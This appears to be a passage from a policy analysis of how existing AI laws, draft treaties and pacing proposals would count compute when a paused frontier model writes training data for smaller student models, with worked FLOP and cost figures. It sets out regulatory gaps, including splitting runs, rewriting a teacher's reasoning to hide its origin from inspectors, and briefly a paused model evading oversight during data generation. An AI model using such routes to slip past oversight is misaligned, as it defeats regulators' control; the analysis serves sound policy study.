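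Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would be worse, because the hundredth student learns as much from a stored answer as the first one did. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>, three students would be enough to bring each one's share down to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and two of them could be worthless. Division does make sense for planning a budget, and Busbridge and colleagues include a case in which a developer trains a teacher, stores its probabilities and reuses them for enough students to justify the compute.

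A better version of the objection is that an inspector can learn almost nothing about the student from the full total, because it comes to 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> whether the student learned from a trillion tokens or from ten answers. In practice, the sum shows only that a teacher above the limit took part, and Pistillo and Villalobos's second remedy establishes that without adding up any compute. That remedy still needs a minimum amount of teaching below which it doesn't apply.

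Developers also object that they can't know the figures. Microsoft argued in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* that a company modifying someone else's model may have no basis for knowing how much compute went into it, because the original developer would report this only to the authorities. The German parliament's lobby register entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) records that Microsoft sent the paper to the economy ministry in June 2025.

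A customer of a closed teacher does face this problem, because it knows how many tokens it received but usually not how many parameters were active or how much hidden reasoning the teacher discarded. If the teacher has between 100 billion and 1 trillion active parameters, generating a trillion tokens took between 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, not counting hidden reasoning. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates. During a pause, even an estimate of upstream compute may be unnecessary, because the government knows which models it has paused and can publish their names.

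Microsoft also complained that tracking the compute behind synthetic data is "technically infeasible", because a developer seldom uses a whole generated dataset and can't isolate the compute behind the part it keeps. Erben and colleagues similarly argue that a developer may generate ten answers or a hundred for each one it keeps, so there is no fixed amount of compute per example.

Both are right about the compute behind a single example, but applying a threshold doesn't require that figure. The developer can use its own logs to add up everything the teacher generated for the project, including what was discarded. Working from outside the company, Epoch AI estimated that generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4, which is known for its heavy use of such data, took about 25% as much compute as the model's pre-training. The share is much higher in the worked run, where a large teacher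 generated every token.

Text on the public web is harder to account for, because if pages written by models count, almost every new student's total will include the training compute of the popular chatbots. Erben and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains such text and which model wrote it. The exemption for open resources avoids these problems, but it also lets anyone exclude the compute behind a paused model's answers by posting them online. An accounting rule can distinguish incidental from deliberate use of model-written text only by what the developer did. The total can leave out compute behind pages that a general web crawl happened to pick up, but it should include compute behind a collection of one model's answers, even if the collection is public.

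A rule that adds up all the compute behind a model works poorly when students train further students. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter student writes 100 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters. Training that model takes 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and generating its data takes 6 × 10<sup>21</sup>, but it inherits more than 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> from the paused model two steps back. Its own students inherit the same amount. After a few years, almost every model would have a frontier model among its ancestors, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between models.

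Erben and colleagues give two rules that limit how fast such totals grow when models are combined. If several models share a base, the developer counts the base once and adds only the compute unique to each. For example, if ten specialists each took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP on top of the same 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP base, a student that merges them would inherit 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup>. If a developer builds a new model out of existing ones, the developer counts only the largest of their totals. Neither rule reduces the total that the billion-parameter model inherits.

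Ending the inheritance after one step would exempt that model, and any developer could get the same exemption at little cost by training an intermediate student between the paused model and the one it wants. Passing on only a fraction of the total at each step would avoid the sharp cutoff, but choosing the fraction would require evidence of how much ability survives from one student to the next. Testing the final student's abilities would settle the matter more directly than either rule.

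Until someone has such evidence, asking for the figures separately is safer. Casper and colleagues recommend itemized reports. A report for the worked run would list the student's starting weights, the tokens it trained on and the number of passes, the teacher's name, the tokens the teacher generated and the share the developer kept, any abandoned runs, and the teacher's own compute if the developer knows it. A regulator can then apply one limit to student compute and another to generation compute, and use the teacher's name to decide whether upstream compute matters.

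## Test the run against existing laws and draft agreements

Once a regulator has itemized figures, the result depends on which ones the law or agreement includes. In the worked example, a paused model with 400 billion active parameters writes 4 trillion tokens, and a new 30-billion-parameter student trains on the best trillion. Training the student takes 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, writing the data takes 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, and training the paused model took 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

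Several texts treat a student differently if it starts from an existing model, so in a second version of the run, the student starts from an older 30-billion-parameter model. The developer trained that model on 10 trillion tokens before the pause, using 1.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Everything else stays the same.

### The European Union's count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't limit how much compute a training run can use.

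Recital 111 of the Act includes compute used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" and lists synthetic data generation as an example, alongside pre-training and fine-tuning. The compute used to generate the paused model's samples therefore counts toward the student's total. That total is 9.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP with only the kept samples and 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> with all of them. The recital does not specify whether discarded samples count, but both totals are below the threshold. The distinction would matter if the developer had kept only one sample in 13, because generating that much text would take about 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

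Counting the paused model's own training would put the student far above the threshold, but the recital doesn't mention a teacher's training. The word "intended" probably excludes it, since the developer trained the paused model to use or sell, and only later had it teach. A teacher trained solely to produce students is a harder case, because its training was intended to enhance them. If that training counts, the Act would include such a teacher's compute but not the paused model's, which would be an odd result for a pause rule to copy.

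The Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a lower threshold, treating a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The student's own training exceeds that threshold, so its provider must publish a summary of the training content. The Commission's template for the summary covers synthetic data and the models that generated it. The summary may therefore reveal the teacher's name even when the student is too small to count as a systemic risk.

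Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the second version of the run, that threshold is 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The student's training alone is below it, but adding the compute for the kept samples brings the total to 9.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If an outside company carries out the run, its duties depend on whether the recital's broad count also applies to modifications. If the original developer carries it out, the guidelines treat the result as a continuation of the same model.

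In this test, the "original model" is the one that supplied the starting weights. The paused model supplied only text, so its compute doesn't count. If it had also supplied the weights, the threshold would rise to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which hardly any distillation run would reach. Because the threshold rises with the original model's compute, the one-third rule is most lenient toward companies that modify the largest models.

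The Commission can also designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. A student model that solves problems only the paused model could solve would be an obvious candidate. But the Commission would be judging a finished model, and a rule meant to stop the training has to apply earlier.

### California's SB 53

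California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count covers the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The definition does not mention synthetic data or teacher models.

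The new student counts for 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a five-hundredth of the threshold. Even if a court also counted the operations used to generate the data, the total would be 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, still well below the threshold. So is the second version's total of about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which includes the older model's training. Neither student is a frontier model under this law, regardless of its capabilities.

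If the developer instead starts from an earlier version of the paused model, the student's training total includes most of 2.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so it is a frontier model from its first training step. SB 53 therefore covers the small run that restores a skill to an earlier version of the same model, but not the run that gives the skill to a separately trained model.

The law also covers the developer's use of the teacher model. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, including those from using its frontier models internally. Having the paused model write 4 trillion tokens of training data is internal use, so the developer has to consider whether the model might evade oversight while doing it. The developer doesn't have to consider what the student will learn, and it may go ahead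 with the run whatever risks it finds.

### New York's clause on distillation

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, explicitly covered distillation. A model counted as a frontier model if it took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million in compute to train, or if a developer made it by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" at a compute cost above $5 million. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed a similar remedy, but theirs covers every student of a large enough teacher, with no minimum cost.

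The worked run falls below the act's $5 million threshold. The act measured compute cost by the "final training run", at average market prices for cloud computing. Training the student takes about 125,000 hours on H100 chips, or roughly $310,000 at an illustrative price of $2.50 an hour. Writing the data would cost about $22 million, but this doesn't count because it happens before the final training run. A student trained at the same efficiency would need about 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to reach the threshold, 16 times as much as this one.

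The definition of distillation was also narrow. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one to similar or equivalent capabilities. The student in the worked example is smaller than its teacher and learns by ordinary supervised training, so it meets the definition if its capabilities come close enough to the paused model's. Qwen's 235-billion-parameter flagship would not, because its teacher was smaller than it was. A student made by merging specialist models of its own size would also fall outside the definition. It is arguable whether on-policy distillation counts as supervised learning, since the teacher's scores can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

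Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. The 2026 amendment rewrote it along the lines of SB 53, effective January 2027. The new definition of a frontier model follows California's and appears to omit the distillation clause, so anyone relying on that clause would need to check the consolidated statute first. If the amendment did remove the clause, this would not affect the worked run, which never reached the $5 million threshold. It would affect student models above about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which New York would have regulated because of their teacher and would now treat like any other model of their size.

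### A treaty that forbids large runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress toward superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that does forbid training. In the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China lead a coalition with three limits:

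- Training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP are illegal.
- Post-training runs above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP are illegal.
- Runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP need advance approval and are open to monitoring.

A training run is "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". The definition lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and some other methods, but not data generation. The paused model's parameters don't change while it generates data, so the 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP it uses don't count. This is inference on an existing model, which the agreement deliberately allows.

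The remaining compute is the student's 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. If the student is a new model, the run is below the training limit but above the monitoring threshold, so it may go ahead with approval. If the student starts from the older model, the run is illegal, because Scher and colleagues classify any training of a model created before the agreement as post-training, and 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP exceeds the post-training limit. The developer could meet that limit by cutting the data from a trillion tokens to 550 billion.

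The lower limit is a response to models that are already public. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had taken more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, and many had open weights. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using these models but feasible to stop them from making large modifications. The limit serves that purpose well, but it also allows a developer with a paused model to train a new student with ten times as much compute as it may use to modify an existing one.

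#### Getting the run approved

To get approval, the developer must declare the run and submit "all training code, all training data" and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the site, and either side can refuse approval or demand changes. If the student model shows worrying abilities during training, the coalition's technical body can order a pause.

The inspectors would therefore have access to the whole trillion tokens. The draft doesn't require the developer to name the model that generated them, although the technical body may ask for further documents. The draft also doesn't list distillation from a frontier model as a ground for refusal, so inspectors who wanted to refuse would have to rely on their general discretion.

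They must also check that the run uses only techniques on an approved list. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the list as a way to keep out algorithms invented after the agreement begins. Distillation is much older, so it would presumably be on the list unless the technical body excluded it. Excluding it would stop the worked run without changing the FLOP limits, but would not affect runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP.

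The draft's main gap is that it leaves those smaller runs unmonitored. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 920 of DeepSeek-R1's answers takes about 1.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per pass, about 6,000 times below the monitoring limit. Thinking Machines' on-policy run used 1.7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, including the teacher's compute, which is about 60 times below the limit. Under the draft, a developer could carry out either run without telling anybody, even on a model that predates the agreement.

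#### Where the draft's wording is uncertain

The definition of a training run is harder to apply when the teacher works during training. In on-policy distillation, the paused model scores each token before the student's next update, so the scoring seems to be part of the student's training. For a trillion tokens, the teacher's scoring takes 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the student's writing takes 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and the student's updates take 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Together they come to 1.04 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, just over the limit for any training run. Nobody would train a student from random weights this way, and a real run would use far fewer tokens. But training on the same trillion tokens would be lawful if the teacher had written them in advance instead of scoring them during the run.

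A developer might also train a new student first on human text and then, in a separate run, on the paused model's text. The draft's definition makes the second run post-training, with a limit of 10<sup>23</sup>. But Scher and colleagues write in their notes that they intend this limit for models created before the agreement, so it is unclear whether it applies to new ones. A developer can avoid the question by mixing both kinds of text in one pre-training run.

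A developer could also stay under the limit by splitting a run, because the article on training sets its limits for each run and has no rule for adding successive runs together. Two runs of 500 billion tokens on the older model would take 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP each, which is below the limit that the combined run breaks. Both runs would need approval, though, so inspectors could refuse the second. MIRI acknowledges that FLOP accounting has technical ambiguities that still need work.

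If the definition included data generation, the worked run's legality would still depend on which samples the developer had to count. Counting only the kept samples would put the new student's total at 9.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, just within the limit, while counting every sample would put it at 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, over the limit.

Elsewhere, the draft lists "data generation" among "methods used to create frontier models". That definition isn't used in the FLOP count, but it suggests that the agreement's separate restrictions on research could cover research into better ways of generating data. MIRI expects these restrictions to limit improvements in data quality to some extent. They may not cover using a known method to have the paused model write more text, because that is production rather than research.

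#### Whether the gap defeats the treaty's purpose

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly but sees no way to know what a model can do before it is trained. It admits that its limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP is a gamble that this much compute is too little to produce superintelligence with the algorithms and data quality available before the agreement. Distillation weakens the assumption about data quality. The best data available before the agreement may include only modest amounts of a frontier model's worked solutions, but a paused model that stays in service can generate trillions more tokens.

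The draft mainly aims to prevent superintelligence, and MIRI hopes that the dangerous level lies somewhere above the best existing models. A student that only catches up with its teacher may therefore not undermine that aim. But MIRI also recommends keeping new models below the current frontier, because nobody knows where the danger begins, and such a student would undo that precaution. A student that passes its teacher, as some did in the experiments described earlier, threatens the main aim more directly.

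The draft also lets the technical body authorize exceptions for safety evaluations, medical technology and other activities that its director-general deems safe, though the United States or China can veto an exception. Some of the authorized activities could use more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A developer that wanted to distill a paused model to remove its fault could apply for an exception.

### Waiting periods

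The American proposals of late 2026 mostly restrict how companies use their models or allocate their chips, rather than the size of a training run. They therefore come closer to covering the step the treaty omits, in which the paused model writes the training data.

Amodei proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable frontier model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the central clause, under which the new model "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models". Writing training data for a model enhances its capabilities, so the clause prohibits generating data for a student that is a frontier model. The clause doesn't define "frontier", however, and may not cover the student in the worked example, which has 30 billion parameters and a small training run. If "frontier" refers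 to size or compute, the developer can start generating the data on the first day of the wait. If it refers to ability, whether the clause applies depends on how capable the student turns out to be.

Where the wait applies, it only delays the run. Writing the data takes 37 days on 10,000 chips and training the student takes about five more on 1,000, so the developer could finish in 42 days. A wait of 60 to 90 days moves that to between day 102 and day 132. A model that had been in service for three months when the pause began would face no wait. Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially, and an agency could use that power to cover a long pause.

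Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not apply that model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI ...". Häggström (2026) quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and considers it hopelessly inadequate. The wording covers a small student model because it refers to "AI models" in general, not just frontier ones. But it restricts only "research", and a company could argue that running an established data pipeline is production. If the commitment does cover data generation, the worked run finishes on day 56 instead of day 42. It is also unclear when the 14 days begin if a pause interrupts the model's training, since that training may never be completed.

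Lifland expects the longer wait to postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it throughout. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that every incremental improvement in a model is subject to it. If companies could still use a new model to write training data during the wait, full automation would presumably be postponed by less.

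During a long pause, a capability freeze is more effective than a deployment lag. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes both. A lag requires a company to do its AI research with models that are at least a certain number of months old, or no more capable than the models it had that many months ago. A freeze bars any model above a set level of capability from doing AI research. A paused model soon becomes old enough to satisfy a lag. Under a freeze set below its capability, it could not write training data for as long as the freeze lasted, provided that the rule counts such writing as AI research.

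### Limits on perplexity

Under OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity, a paused model could generate any amount of text, and a regulator would test only the student model trained on that text.

The student in the worked example would probably pass. It is far smaller than its teacher and was trained on a hundredth as many tokens, so it should predict general text less well. If the limit were set just below the paused model's perplexity, to stop anyone from going further, the student's perplexity would be above the limit even if the student matched the paused model at finding software flaws. The margin is unknown until someone sets the first limit. A student that started from the older weights would probably pass too.

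### Shares of compute

The AI Futures Project proposes limiting how much of a company's compute goes into making models more capable. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), the project's proposals include minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. A minimum share for customers wouldn't specifically restrict data generation. A company with 100,000 chips could give half of them to customers and still have five times as many as it needs to generate the student's data.

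The minimum may even increase the supply of training data, because more of the paused model's output reaches customers who can save it. Gan's economic model of these choices omits this effect. In the model, compute for customers has no effect on when new capabilities arrive, so moving chips from customers to safety research doesn't change the timing. If customers train competitive student models on the output they buy, the timing also depends on customers' share of compute.

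*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a November proposal from the same group, suggests a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research and development. It lists "data generation or filtering" among the activities that count, and it includes any work that makes models more capable, even if that work also improves safety. The worked run's 3.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of writing therefore count in full, along with the student's training. This is the only one of these texts that both names data generation and limits it.

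They also address an obvious way around the cap, which is training on answers a company has already given to customers. Companies would have to record whether each customer request feeds into training, including when another model paraphrases the answer first. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that has moved compute away from capabilities research, that research still takes 19% of compute, but the capabilities total is 20%. The other 1% appears to be compute spent on customer requests that the company later trained on.

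The worked run would still fit under the cap. A company with 100,000 chips could use 15,000 for capabilities work. Writing the data takes 10,000, and training the student takes fewer. The company would have to put off other projects, which is the purpose of the cap, but it could finish the student on schedule. Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the takeoff of AI research by AI systems. A company that expected this delay might use its allowance on whatever gives the most capability per chip, and distillation from a finished model is a strong candidate.

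A cap of this kind depends on what counts as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define this in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their work to avoid it. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as a capabilities activity than miss work that speeds up AI. By that principle, having a paused model write a trillion tokens of training data should count.

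Westover and Sheffield's exclusions make it less certain whether some distillation would be covered. They would exclude narrow safety work and narrow product development, but would drop both exclusions if the boundaries proved too hard to judge. A company could describe a small, cheap student model as a product, or describe training a student to lack the paused model's fault as safety work. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for most research, but it would miss small distillation runs like the one that used 920 of R1's answers.

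### Results for the worked run

The table applies each text to both versions of the run, assuming that the paused model's developer carries them out.

| Text | Writing the training data | New student | Student from the older model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and 2025 guidelines | Counted toward 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Allowed; general-purpose model, below the systemic-risk threshold | Allowed; continuation of the older model |
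| California, SB 53 | Not counted; internal-use risks need assessment | Allowed; not a frontier model | Allowed; not a frontier model |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | Not counted toward the $5 million | Allowed; too cheap to be covered | Allowed; too cheap to be covered |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Apparently as in California | Allowed; not a frontier model | Allowed; not a frontier model |
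| MIRI's draft agreement | Exempt if done before training; unclear if the teacher scores during training | Allowed with approval | Banned |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Caught if the student is a "frontier" model | Delayed at most | Delayed at most |
| Anthropic's 14 days | Unclear; depends on whether it is "research" | Delayed at most | Delayed at most |
| OpenAI's perplexity limits | Exempt | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
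| AI Futures' minimum share for customers | Not singled out | Allowed with the remaining chips | Allowed with the remaining chips |
| AI Futures' 15% cap | Caught | Allowed within the cap | Allowed within the cap |
| Westover and Sheffield's definition | Probably caught; small runs negligible | Depends on the cap that uses the definition | Depends on the cap that uses the definition |

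## Decide whether the run counts as frontier training

The laws and drafts treat the worked run differently partly because their definitions of a frontier model differ. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) reviews the definitions in use and finds no single agreed one. Some compare a model's abilities with those of the best existing models, others also include its size or training compute, and one view it lists is that the term is just hype. Anyone ruling on a run during a pause therefore has to choose a test, which could be the run's size, its descent from the paused model, the capability of the resulting model, or the run's purpose.

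Suppose a government pauses a model because it can find and exploit software flaws, and forbids training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The paused model solves 80% of the problems in a hacking test, while the best model that anyone can download solves 55%. The paused model's developer then proposes four students:

- The economy model is the 30-billion-parameter student from the worked run. The developer wants to serve customers more cheaply.
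- The redesign has 400 billion active parameters, as many as the paused model, but a new architecture that needs less compute for long documents. It trains from scratch on text that the paused model wrote.
- The successor is a new base model with 1 trillion active parameters. The paused model wrote a tenth of its training data.
- The specialist is an 8-billion-parameter model that had trained on 15 trillion tokens before the pause. The developer trains it on the paused model's worked solutions, then uses reinforcement learning until it passes the paused model at hacking.

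The table gives illustrative figures. The scores are forecasts, since the judge has to decide before the training starts.

| Model | New training (FLOP) | Tokens from the paused model | Hacking test | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paused model | – | – | 80% | 80% |
| Economy model | 1.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 trillion | 50% | 65% |
| Redesign | 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10 trillion | 80% | 80% |
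| Successor | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 5 trillion | 90% | 88% |
| Specialist | 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 20 billion | 88% | 40% |

### Size

Judged by size alone, only the successor's run counts as frontier training, and it would count even without a teacher. The redesign would also count under the limit Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for distilled models, which is ten times lower. The economy model and the specialist would fall below even the 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and the specialist's run is so small that the draft wouldn't require the developer to report it.

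A judge can apply this test before the run starts, but compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper on American law, warns that definitions built on several layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Distillation weakens the link between compute and capability. The specialist needs the least new compute to train of the four students, but it has the second-highest hacking score.

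The same paper describes how an earlier proxy became obsolete. American export controls once defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers became faster, the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

### Descent

All four students count by descent, because the paused model taught each of them. The share of teacher-written data is a poor guide to which students, if any, to exempt. The paused model wrote all of the economy model's training data but only about 0.13% of all the tokens the specialist has trained on. An exemption for shares below 1% would cover the specialist, which is better at hacking than its teacher, but not the economy model, which is much worse at it than the teacher.

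Descent is also hard to define when other models come in between. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a developer that uses a GPT model to make training data for a small model that converts PDF files to clean text. The developer then converts many documents with the small model and trains a new model on the text, often from scratch. Interconnects leaves open whether the new model is distilled from GPT. It would be odd to call it distilled if people wrote the documents, but under a strict descent test it would still count as distilled.

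Rewriting can hide a much closer link to the paused model. *TraceForge* (2026) describes a method that keeps the answers from Anthropic's Fable 5 but replaces the reasoning behind them. A generator writes new reasoning in the style of the student's own model family, and a critic model keeps it indistinguishable from that family's real reasoning. On two programming tests, a student trained on this data beat one trained on Fable 5's own reasoning at nearly every checkpoint. A developer may therefore rewrite a paused model's output just to train a better student, and an inspector reading the data could mistake the reasoning for the student family's own.

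### Capability

Under the capability test, the judge compares the student with the paused model. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul in 2024, define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. By that definition, the successor and the redesign count, but the economy model doesn't. The specialist doesn't count either, because it isn't general-purpose. Yet it is better than the paused model at the ability that led to the pause, so a judge should compare the abilities that led to the pause separately from general ability.

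The models that a run is compared against should also stay fixed. If "the most advanced models" includes students trained during the pause, each student that slightly surpasses the previous best raises the level that the next can reach without counting as frontier training.

*Legal Considerations* points out that a model's capabilities generally can't be measured until after training. This test therefore suits a rule on release better than a rule on training. California's senate tried to deal with this problem in SB 1047, which the governor later vetoed. The version the senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model from 2024. The final version dropped this clause and added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Even the May version based the expectation on the amount of compute,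 so it might not have covered a student whose performance came from its data.

Predicting performance is easier for distillation than for ordinary training, because the teacher already exists. The judge can make the forecast described earlier from the teacher's score, the student's starting score and a small pilot run. The forecast is least reliable for the specialist, whose last gains come from reinforcement learning.

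### Purpose

The developer would probably describe the economy model as a product, the redesign as research, the specialist as a tool for defending software, and only the successor as an attempt to advance the frontier. Even if these descriptions are honest, they may not settle much, because the developer can put the economy model to work on AI research the day its training ends. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) separates authorized from adversarial distillation, but that distinction mostly concerns permission, which a company distilling its own model always has.

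Pistillo and Villalobos faced a similar problem in separating legitimate fine-tuning from disguised retraining, and they set a compute threshold instead of judging intent. From published data on pre-training, they calculated that a model needs about 14.4% more compute for a statistically significant improvement in predicting text. They would therefore count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the model's original training compute. The specialist's new training used less than 1% of the compute that produced its starting weights, so by this measure it is ordinary fine-tuning. But the calculation assumes more data of the usual kind, whereas the specialist learned from a stronger model's solutions.

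Purpose is more useful for granting exceptions, like those in MIRI's draft. *Article IV*, part of a draft treaty that If Anyone Builds It published to accompany a book on superintelligence, allows similar exceptions by a two-thirds vote of an executive council. A developer that wants an exemption has a reason to produce evidence of its purpose, and inspectors can later check whether the developer kept to that purpose.

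### The dispute over counting distillation

Supporters of counting distillation as frontier training can point to how little training it takes. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) reports about 622 GPU-hours for a distilled 8-billion-parameter model, compared with an estimated 1.2 million to train a model of that size from scratch. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), training on worked solutions from three commercial models raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from under 1% to between 52% and 55%. Training on only the questions and final answers raised it to 3.4%. An inspector looking for large runs would overlook training on this scale.

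However, these results fall well short of showing frontier capability from little compute. At 40% utilization, 622 H100-hours would train an 8-billion-parameter model on only about 19 billion tokens, so the distilled model almost certainly started from pretrained weights. The Llama student reached only 12% to 16% on MATH, a harder test, compared with 11% after training on questions and final answers alone. And a base model that solves under 1% of school arithmetic problems may mostly be failing to present its answers properly, which is easy to teach.

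Opponents can add that training a weaker student does not advance the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that distillation in general "cannot be directly used to advance state-of-the-art model capabilities", because it needs an existing teacher.

The word "directly" allows an indirect route, in which distillation uses little compute to bring a student to the point where another method can take it further. The specialist is an example. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports that repeated training roughly doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a fresh exam. In each generation, the best version so far attempts every training task several times, a separate verifier grades the attempts, and new candidates train on the results. A candidate that earns promotion starts the next generation. In one variant, when every attempt at a task fails, the student learns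 by self-distillation instead, with the failed checks and any reference solution as the hint.

This model improved without a stronger teacher, so opponents may argue that its gains are a reason to regulate reinforcement learning rather than distillation. They would be partly right, but distillation still matters because reinforcement learning gets no signal from tasks that the student always fails, and a student of the paused model starts with many more tasks it can sometimes solve. Each generation can also be a small run, so a limit on the size of single runs could miss all of the improvement. Nobody knows how far this improvement would go at the frontier, where a model has less room to improve than a 4-billion-parameter one.

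#### More copies for research

A smaller model of equal skill also lets its owner run more copies with the same compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's lead over China in AI compute, about nine to one, will increasingly give it more AI researchers and more experiments running in parallel. Because generation compute rises with the number of active parameters, the compute for one copy of the 400-billion-parameter paused model could run 13 copies of the economy model. If the two were equally skilled, switching would multiply the developer's AI workforce by 13 without any new chips, a larger factor than the American lead in compute.

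The economy model is less skilled than the paused model, but this matters less where a program can check the work. It solves half the hacking problems on one attempt, while the paused model solves 80%. If three attempts by the economy model were independent, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time, and together they would use less than a quarter of the compute of one attempt by the paused model. In practice, a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, so the gain from extra attempts would be smaller.

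Weaker skill matters more on long tasks that nobody checks along the way. If a research project has 20 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes 67% of such projects, while one that is right 95% of the time finishes only 36%. The economy model would therefore speed up work such as optimizing code, where tests are quick and reliable, much more than choosing what to investigate.

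#### Ordinary users and researchers

Counting distillation would also burden many people who have nothing to do with the frontier. Users would lose cheaper models, including some small enough to run on their own machines. According to Interconnects, hasty rules would probably hurt academics and smaller companies most, and most startups and research groups have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini to some extent. Larger companies do it too. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese models with public weights, and Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

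Most of the burden would fall on the people training students, not on the organizations that own the likely teachers. Pistillo and Villalobos think the burden would be manageable, since fewer than 20 organizations had developed models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2024, but those are the organizations that own the teachers. They also mention that a team of six made Orca, a student of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, and that Hugging Face's website listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Llama.

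A better reply is that a pause can apply only to named models. Researchers would lose one teacher model but could go on distilling every other model. This reply is weaker if the pause covers every company's leading models, or if it also covers student models several steps removed from a paused model, like the one trained on converted PDF files.

#### What small models can already do

A student model can be dangerous even if it is well behind the frontier. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% on six standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then estimated the compute needed to run disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns based on real cases, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware.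 Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that cost little second-hand, would provide more compute than the upper estimate for any of the campaigns.

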